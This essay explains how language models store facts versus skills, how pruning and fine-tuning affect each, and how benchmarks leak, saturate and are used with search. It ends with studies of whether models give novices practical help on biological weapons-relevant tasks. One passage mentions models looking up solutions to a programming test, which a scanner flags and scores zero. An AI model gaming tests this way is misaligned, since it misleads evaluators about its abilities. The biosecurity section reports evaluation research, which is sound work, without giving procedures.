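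### Which documents a model learns from

If procedures are shared and facts are not, the two should also depend on the training text in different ways. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated which pretraining documents had made a model more likely to give each of its answers. Measuring this exactly would mean retraining the model without each document in turn, which would take far too much compute. They instead used *influence functions*, which estimate the effect of removing a document by comparing how training on the document and training on the answer would each change the weights.

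Researchers studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and ranked 5 million documents by their influence on each model's handling of 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. When two mathematical questions required the same calculation with different numbers, the documents that influenced one tended to influence the other. Factual questions mostly did not share influential documents in this way. For questions about the slope of a line, documents containing a formula or code for slopes were among the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

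The researchers then looked for the answers themselves in the 500 most influential documents. They found the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. They found answers to mathematical questions only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. Documents outside the top 500 contained some of the steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so this wasn't simply because the answers were missing from the text.

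This is the most direct evidence that models learn procedures from shared examples, but the 5 million documents were only a sample of the pretraining text, so the models could have relied on rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the most influential documents were clearly relevant to the questions. The mathematics was also simple, and the researchers chose kinds of problem that the models already got right at least 80% of the time.

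In the larger model, a small number of top documents unexpectedly accounted for a larger share of the influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones. The researchers suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over many documents. That fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models store more when the text repeats each fact more often. So facts don't necessarily depend on fewer documents than procedures do. The clearer difference is that the documents that help with one fact are little help with another.

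### Removing what only a few texts use

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues looked for the same difference inside the weights in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). They measured *curvature*, which is how sharply a model's prediction errors increase when its weights change in a particular direction. Averaged over many texts, curvature is high in directions that many of the texts depend on. It is much lower in a direction that only one memorised passage depends on, because other passages depend on other directions.

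Researchers deleted the low-curvature directions from three layers of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights. Before the edit, the model could continue 99.9% of a set of memorised passages word for word, compared with 3.4% afterwards. The table shows how much of its original performance the model kept on different kinds of task.

| Kind of task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
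| Open-book questions | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Most of this fits the storage explanation, since the model could still use a document almost as well as before but was worse at recalling facts. The edit also affected recall of rare facts more than common ones. Accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

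Arithmetic is an exception. It is a skill, because the answer follows from the question, but the edit damaged it more than it damaged recall. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same working as the original until it had to add 20, 80 and 160, and then gave 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may have memorised sums, or that exact calculation may need weights that little else uses, but they don't determine which.

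On this evidence, dividing a model's abilities by how widely it uses the weights behind them is more accurate than dividing them into facts and skills. Common facts and logical reasoning both survived the edit fairly well, while rare facts and exact sums did not. But some of the losses may be general damage, because the edited model also became worse at predicting ordinary text.

### Teaching facts after pretraining

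The order of training also matters, because later training is a poor time to add facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) *fine-tuned* (further trained) PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model, on factual questions and answers. Beforehand, they sampled 170 answers to each question from the model and classed the fact as unknown if none was right.

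The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and learning them made it worse at recalling other facts. When every training example was unknown, accuracy on separate test questions was 37.5% if the researchers stopped training at the best moment and 25.8% if they continued until the model had learned every example. On test questions that the model had reliably answered before fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

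The researchers summarised the effect with a formula:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the number of known examples the model has learned, as a share of all the training examples, and u is the same for unknown examples. If half the examples are known, a model that has learned only those should score about 40.6%, and one that has learned all the examples should score about 36.4%. Stopping early therefore avoids most of the harm, but the model also doesn't learn most of the new facts.

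It isn't clear why new facts do this damage. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes one possible explanation from earlier research. After a model learns new facts, the names in them become more likely to appear in its answers to unrelated questions.

Fine-tuning seems to be better at helping a model use facts it has already stored than at teaching it new ones. Training on facts the model had got right only some of the time led to 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% after training on facts it had always got right. This makes sense if the model had stored many facts that it couldn't reliably retrieve. These results come from one older model and one style of question, so the exact figures won't carry over to current models.

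### Small models that reason well but recall little

Developers also affect the balance between recall and skill through the text they choose for pretraining. They can have a model write some of it, and this *synthetic* text can consist largely of worked problems. A thousand worked problems give a model a lot of practice at one method but contain almost no facts such as when companies were founded. A small model trained mostly on such text should therefore reason well but recall few facts.

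The cause would be what the text contains, not that a model wrote it. Allen-Zhu and Li had Llama 2 write 40 versions of each invented biography, and models trained on them stored nearly as many bits per weight as models trained on biographies written from fixed templates. Varied wording can even help. They note that a model trained on only one wording of a fact may recite the sentence but almost never answer a question about it.

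Cohen and colleagues' experiment provides the clearest evidence that the content of the text matters. When names were replaced with placeholders, the model lost nearly all recall but could still answer from a passage. However, no developer would make such an extreme change to a commercial model.

Evidence from models in ordinary use is harder to interpret. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) compared a Qwen model and a Llama model, both *distilled* (trained on the output of a stronger model). The Qwen model reasoned better but did much worse when answering MuSiQue's questions without any documents. The paper attributes this to Qwen having fewer weights and concludes that size affects knowledge more than reasoning.

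That may be right, but the two families were also pretrained on different text. Kim and colleagues' Qwen model did far worse on Natural Questions Open than their Llama model of about the same size, so size can't explain that gap. To separate the two causes, someone would have to train models of the same size on the same amount of text and vary only the share of worked problems.

### When compression harms reasoning first

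Several experiments had the opposite result to Jin and colleagues'. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed a block of whole *layers*, the successive stages through which a model processes its input. They chose the block that changed its input least, then trained the model briefly to repair the damage.

Llama 2 models kept most of their accuracy on MMLU until about half of their layers were removed. The limit was about 35% of layers for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for Qwen models. But removing any layers at all harmed performance on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Gromov and colleagues concluded that the early layers are probably critical for storing facts, while deeper layers matter for more complex tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

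Other work supports the finding about mathematics but not such a neat division between layers. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that removing early or middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B also lowered its score on a mathematics test by up to 6 percentage points.

Pruning individual weights can also harm reasoning more than knowledge. *UniComp* (2026) reports that after pruning with Wanda, Llama-3.1-8B kept 83.7% of its performance on knowledge tests but only 40.2% on reasoning tests. Jin and colleagues also tried Wanda, so the choice of pruning method can't fully explain the disagreement.

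The knowledge tests probably explain part of it. MMLU and the knowledge tests in *UniComp* are multiple-choice, so a model can score points by guessing or by recognising an answer it couldn't have produced. Suppose a model's score on a four-option test, where guessing gets 25%, falls from 65% to 54.4%. The model has kept 83.7% of its score, but its lead over guessing has fallen from 40 points to 29.4, or to about 73% of what it was. Jin and colleagues made their models write out the answers to closed-book questions, which is a harder test of recall.

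The studies also tested different skills. Jin and colleagues' tasks required a model to find an answer in a text or apply a rule once. A mathematics problem may take many steps, and one mistake can make the answer wrong. If pruning lowers a model's chance of getting each step right from 99% to 95%, its chance of success falls by only four percentage points on a one-step task, but from 82% to 36% on a task with 20 steps.

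Skills that need less reasoning seem to survive the removal of layers. Gromov and colleagues' models kept their accuracy on BoolQ's questions about a passage for about as long as on MMLU. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing a single layer could severely damage a model's mathematics and programming but usually did little harm to its one-sentence summaries of news articles. Some of the damaged models failed at sums as simple as (7 + 5) − 6, which agrees with Merullo and colleagues' finding that arithmetic is unusually fragile.

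Some of the harm that pruning does to reasoning is avoidable. Pruning methods decide which weights matter by using sample text, which normally contains only prompts. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) added the model's own step-by-step reasoning to the sample and found that pruning did substantially less damage to performance in mathematics and programming. Earlier experiments may therefore have removed weights that the models needed for reasoning because the sample text contained none.

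These results don't undermine the claim that storing more facts takes more weights, because the best support for that claim comes from models trained at different sizes, and pruning a finished model is a different test. But the results contradict the broader claim that skills survive compression better than facts. That seems to be true of finding answers in a document, and probably of writing short summaries, but not of arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. A procedure may take up few weights and still be fragile, because losing some of them can stop it working altogether, whereas the same loss might remove only a few facts.

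## What the distinction changes in practice

The distinction between facts and skills affects which kind of test to use. It often also affects how to keep the test from leaking into training text, when to replace it, whether to let the model search the web, and how hard to try to improve the model's score.

### Test material in the training text

*Leakage* is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. If a model was pretrained on a company history and correctly answers "1923" to a question about the company, it learned the fact in the ordinary way, and the answer should count. But if it was trained on a worked answer to a reasoning problem in the test, it may repeat that answer without being able to solve new problems, so the score no longer measures the skill.

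Leakage can still spoil a recall test, because the test covers only a sample of the facts the tester cares about. A developer who trains a model on the test's questions teaches it real facts, but only those the test covers. The model could then answer every tax law question on the test correctly, even though it learned hardly any tax law from the training.

To detect whether developers have trained on its test questions, Artificial Analysis publishes some AA-Omniscience questions and keeps the rest private. When it launched v1.1 in October 2026, it compared 86 models' net scores on the two sets. The correlation was 0.991, and models averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions. If many developers had trained on the public questions, those scores should have been noticeably higher.

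However, v1.1 left out the 600 questions published with the first version, so its public questions had probably been public only briefly at the time of the check. The result may mainly show that the two sets are equally hard, which is still useful because a later gap would then point to leakage.

The averages could also hide one model that had trained on the public questions. If it gained 17 points that way, the mean difference across 86 models would change by only 0.2 points. The correlation wouldn't change at all if every model gained the same amount. It is better to compare each model's accuracy on the public questions with its accuracy on the rest. But if 600 of the 3,000 questions are public, the difference for a model that gets half of them right has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the check could easily miss a model that had memorised two dozen answers.

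Old tests are especially risky for measuring skills. General-purpose models recently beat the best automated methods from the early CASP competitions, in which entrants predict the shapes of proteins. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang tested one such model with stronger controls for memorisation and attributed its apparent skill to recall. The source of the answer matters to a biologist designing a new protein, though it may not matter to one who only needs the shape of a well-studied protein.

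The safest skill tests use unpublished answers. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes OpenAI's Bio-Probe test, in which a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics for the test, which is too few to separate models of similar ability. The test will also lose its protection against memorization once the academics publish.

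### How tests age

Facts change, so a recall test's answer key can go out of date and mark a correct answer wrong. FACTS Search kept a question only if three people agreed that its answer was unlikely to change within five years. The answer to 312 × 47 will never change, so arithmetic tests don't have this problem.

Both kinds of test can become too easy. AA-Omniscience v1.1 has 3,000 questions, half as many as the version Jackson and colleagues described. Artificial Analysis removed the published questions and those that had become saturated (too easy to separate models), corrected others and added new ones. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

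CritPt v2, a test of research-level physics, has a similar problem. Its "hard subset" leaves out 30 of the 70 problems because seven leading models solved them on all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and half of the other 40 scores 71% on the full set and 50% on the hard subset. Anyone who wants to measure progress across such a change has to run the older models on the new version.

Test writers can nearly always make a recall test harder by asking about more obscure facts, but few users may need those facts. Harder skill problems usually have more steps or combine more skills, so they may measure something different from the original test. A pump dealer who already gets good enough summaries from a model has no reason to care about a harder summarising test.

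New questions don't prevent saturation. VentureBeat reports that Artificial Analysis dropped the mathematics test AIME 2025, the programming test LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro from version 4.0 of its general index. LiveCodeBench continually adds new competition problems, which protects it from leakage, but models can still get better at competition problems.

Judge models also go out of date. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its graders in August, scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same. A tester who changes judges should therefore regrade the old responses. Regrading matters more for summaries than for founding dates, because judges rarely make mistakes on short answers.

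### Letting the model search

With search switched on, a model doesn't need to have stored a fact, but it must find a page that states the fact and read it correctly. FACTS Search tests this with 1,884 questions, and every model uses the same search engine. People wrote 328 of the questions, choosing ones that a single search wouldn't answer. Cheng and colleagues generated the rest automatically from Wikipedia and Google's database of facts. In one question, the model has to name the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*, which requires identifying the creator, finding the films he wrote and comparing their dates.

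GPT-5 mini scored 67.9% on FACTS Search and 16.0% on FACTS Parametric. The 52-point difference does not measure the benefit of search, because the two tests use different questions that were filtered in different ways. To measure that benefit, a tester has to ask the model the same questions with search off and on.

Cheng and colleagues took questions about obscure subjects and replaced each subject's name with a description, much as "John Lennon" might become "Yoko Ono's spouse". Gemini models available at the time answered 30% of these questions correctly without search and 38% with it.

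That eight-point gain is small compared with the results on SimpleQA Verified, where models with tools answer nearly all the single-fact questions correctly. Search probably helps most when a single page states the answer, and less when the model has to work out what to look for next. But the models that gained eight points are old, and newer ones may search much better.

Search can also change which model is better. Gemini 2.5 Pro was far ahead of GPT-5 mini on recall but four points behind it on FACTS Search. Some of the reversal may come from the filter, which was based on the closely related Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even so, a recall score is a poor basis for choosing a model that will always have search switched on.

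Models still make many errors when they can search. After subtracting correct and declined answers, GPT-4.1 got about 32% of the FACTS Search questions wrong, Gemini 3 Pro 12% and GPT-5 mini 10%. The published scores don't show the causes. A model might answer from a false memory instead of searching, miss the right page, misread it, or rely on a page that is wrong. It might also combine correct facts badly. If it overlooks one early film by the creator of *The Sopranos*, it can get every date right and still name the wrong film. Most of these are failures of skill, so the tester should save the model's searches and the pages it read, and check where each wrong answer began.

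Searching can also lead a model to the test's own answers. Looking up the answer is the task when a factual question allows search, but it defeats the purpose of a programming test. Artificial Analysis therefore scores any FrontierCode 2.0 attempt as zero if its scanner flags the attempt for looking up the solution.

### Getting the best out of a model

A low score may mean that a model lacks a capability, or that the tester hasn't found the right way to draw it out. Testers commonly try adding examples to the prompt, allowing the model more reasoning, or fine-tuning it.

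Five example questions about firms' founding dates, with their answers, show a model the answer format but not when a sixth firm was founded. If the examples raise its recall score a lot, the model had probably stored the facts already and was declining to answer or using the wrong format. Examples can do more for a skill because they can show the procedure itself. In Jin and colleagues' rule-learning task, the model could learn the rule only from the examples.

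Reasoning can help a model retrieve facts it has stored, but the benefit eventually levels off. Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5.2 on AA-Omniscience at three effort settings, from high to maximum, and its accuracy was 77%, 78% and 79%. All three settings involve a lot of reasoning, so the small differences don't show how much worse recall would be without any. A model can work out the answer to a sum it has never seen, but it can't work out an arbitrary date it never stored, however long it reasons.

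**Fine-tuning.** Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning mainly improves a model's use of facts it has already stored. With skills, fine-tuning may teach an ability that the tester only wanted to reveal. If a few dozen examples produce a large improvement, the model probably had most of the skill already. After many thousands of examples, the score mostly shows what the model can learn. A tester may need to know that about an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads it can fine-tune it.

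A tester who gets the best out of a model may overestimate what ordinary users will get from it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave medical scenarios to models alone and to members of the public who could consult the same models. The models alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, so they had the knowledge, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than a control group.

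### Hazardous knowledge and practical help

This gap matters when developers and governments assess whether a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The simplest tests measure hazardous knowledge. WMDP, published in 2024, does this with multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A high score shows that a model can recognise correct statements about these subjects, but not that a novice would ask it the right questions, notice when it is wrong, or be able to carry out its advice in a laboratory.

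According to a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, companies used to rule out some risks by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology tests. Models now outperform experts on most of those tests, so the tests can no longer provide that reassurance. Search also makes a low score less reassuring, because a model may be able to find facts it hasn't stored.

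The Virology Capabilities Test is closer to practice than WMDP. Each question describes a problem that arises in laboratory work, and the model must pick out every correct statement from a list. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities. Diagnosing a failed experiment takes skill as well as facts, but the test measures only the model's answers to expert-written questions.

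Models can also do more than answer questions. *ABC-Bench* (2026) sets multi-step tasks that require both biology and software, and leading models match or exceed experts on it. One model wrote and ran a procedure that worked on a laboratory robot. So the main uncertainty is how much a model's knowledge and skill help someone who has neither.

#### Trials with novices

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied this with computer-based tasks. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with AI models and working with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, each worked under only one condition. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of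 the four sets that had expert scores.

The ratio sounds more impressive than the underlying accuracies, which *Novice Uplift?*, a commentary on the study, puts at about 5% without AI and 17% with it. Those figures give a ratio of about 3.4, so the published ratio presumably includes statistical adjustments. As in the medical study, the models often did better alone than with a novice. A few participants also found questions from two of the public tests online, although Zhang and colleagues asked them not to look at the answers. Scale AI, which helped run the study, points out that anyone who learned something from the models would still have to put it into practice.

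Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that step in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that model parts of the process of making a virus. The AI models ran without safety classifiers, so refusals are less likely to explain the results.

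Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have given that group the higher success rate. The researchers had expected 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it can't rule out a substantial benefit.

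Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps. A pooled analysis of the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

This 1.4 isn't directly comparable to the 4.16 from the computer study, because a success rate of 55.3% can't even double, while an accuracy of 5% has plenty of room to rise. Still, the studies together are decent evidence that mid-2025 models could help a novice at the bench less than their strong results on questions and computer tasks suggested.

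Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. Novices may not recognise bad advice or know what to ask next, and laboratory work involves hands-on skills that are hard to explain in text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so more access alone might not have helped much.

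#### Newer models may do better

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) argue that lack of hands-on skill explains less of the result than it first seemed. They and their colleagues reread the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. The notebooks showed that only 29 used a combination of materials and method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

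Choosing the materials was a computer task, and the models often gave wrong advice on it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. They expect a new trial could show a larger benefit. That seems likely, but the 41% may be too high an estimate for everyone else, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Better advice on old questions also isn't evidence of how much novices would achieve with it.

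*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and warns against relying on laboratory inexperience for security. Hong and colleagues' trial gives this some support, since more than half of the novices with only the internet succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor. But the other core tasks were harder than expected, so inexperience was still an obstacle.

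Developers have started to add tests closer to laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks on interpreting raw experimental data. For its Beam model, Reflection ran a small trial in which novices wrote plans. The company acknowledges in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that the trial doesn't capture laboratory skill, troubleshooting or access to equipment, and says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials.

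Full trials are slow and expensive. Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The METR post proposes running such trials about every six months to check whether the quicker tests still predict practical help. It also warns that a trial can underestimate a model's real-world effect if participants haven't learned to use the model well.

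### Choosing a model for two jobs

Suppose a pump dealer needs a model for a telephone desk, where it will answer staff questions about manufacturers without access to documents or search. The dealer also needs a model to summarise suppliers' files.

AA-Omniscience is a good place for the desk to start. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right and about 12% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4%, so it gets at most 4% of all the questions wrong. The headline results don't include its accuracy, but versions of Claude Fable 5.2 hold the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy is no more than about 65%. At 65%, it would get 4% of the remaining 35% wrong, or 1.4% of all the questions.

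If a wrong answer costs the dealer k times as much as a right answer is worth, the value of 100 answers is

value = number correct − k × number wrong

If Gemini 4 Carbon is 65% accurate, the two models tie when 79 − 12k = 65 − 1.4k, so k is about 1.3. If it is only 50% accurate, they tie when k is 2.9. Ordering the wrong pump probably costs far more than telling a customer that someone will call back, so Gemini 4 Carbon looks like the better choice. The dealer should check this by asking both models about 200 questions on the manufacturers it deals with.

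These figures give little guidance on summarising. Artificial Analysis runs two tests that are more relevant. GDP.pdf sets tasks on long professional documents, but its judge gets only the task, the answer and one criterion at a time, not the document, so it can miss an invented claim that no criterion covers. Harvey LAB-AA, which uses legal tasks, checks the work against the source documents and gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination.

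After using these tests to make a shortlist, the dealer could have two models summarise 40 of its own files and grade the results by hand. Suppose the first model covers 82% of 400 key facts and makes serious unsupported claims in two summaries, while the second covers 71% and makes such claims in three. The difference in coverage is large enough to act on, but the difference in serious errors could easily be due to chance. The dealer should use the first model to summarise its files, even if the second is the better choice for the telephone desk.
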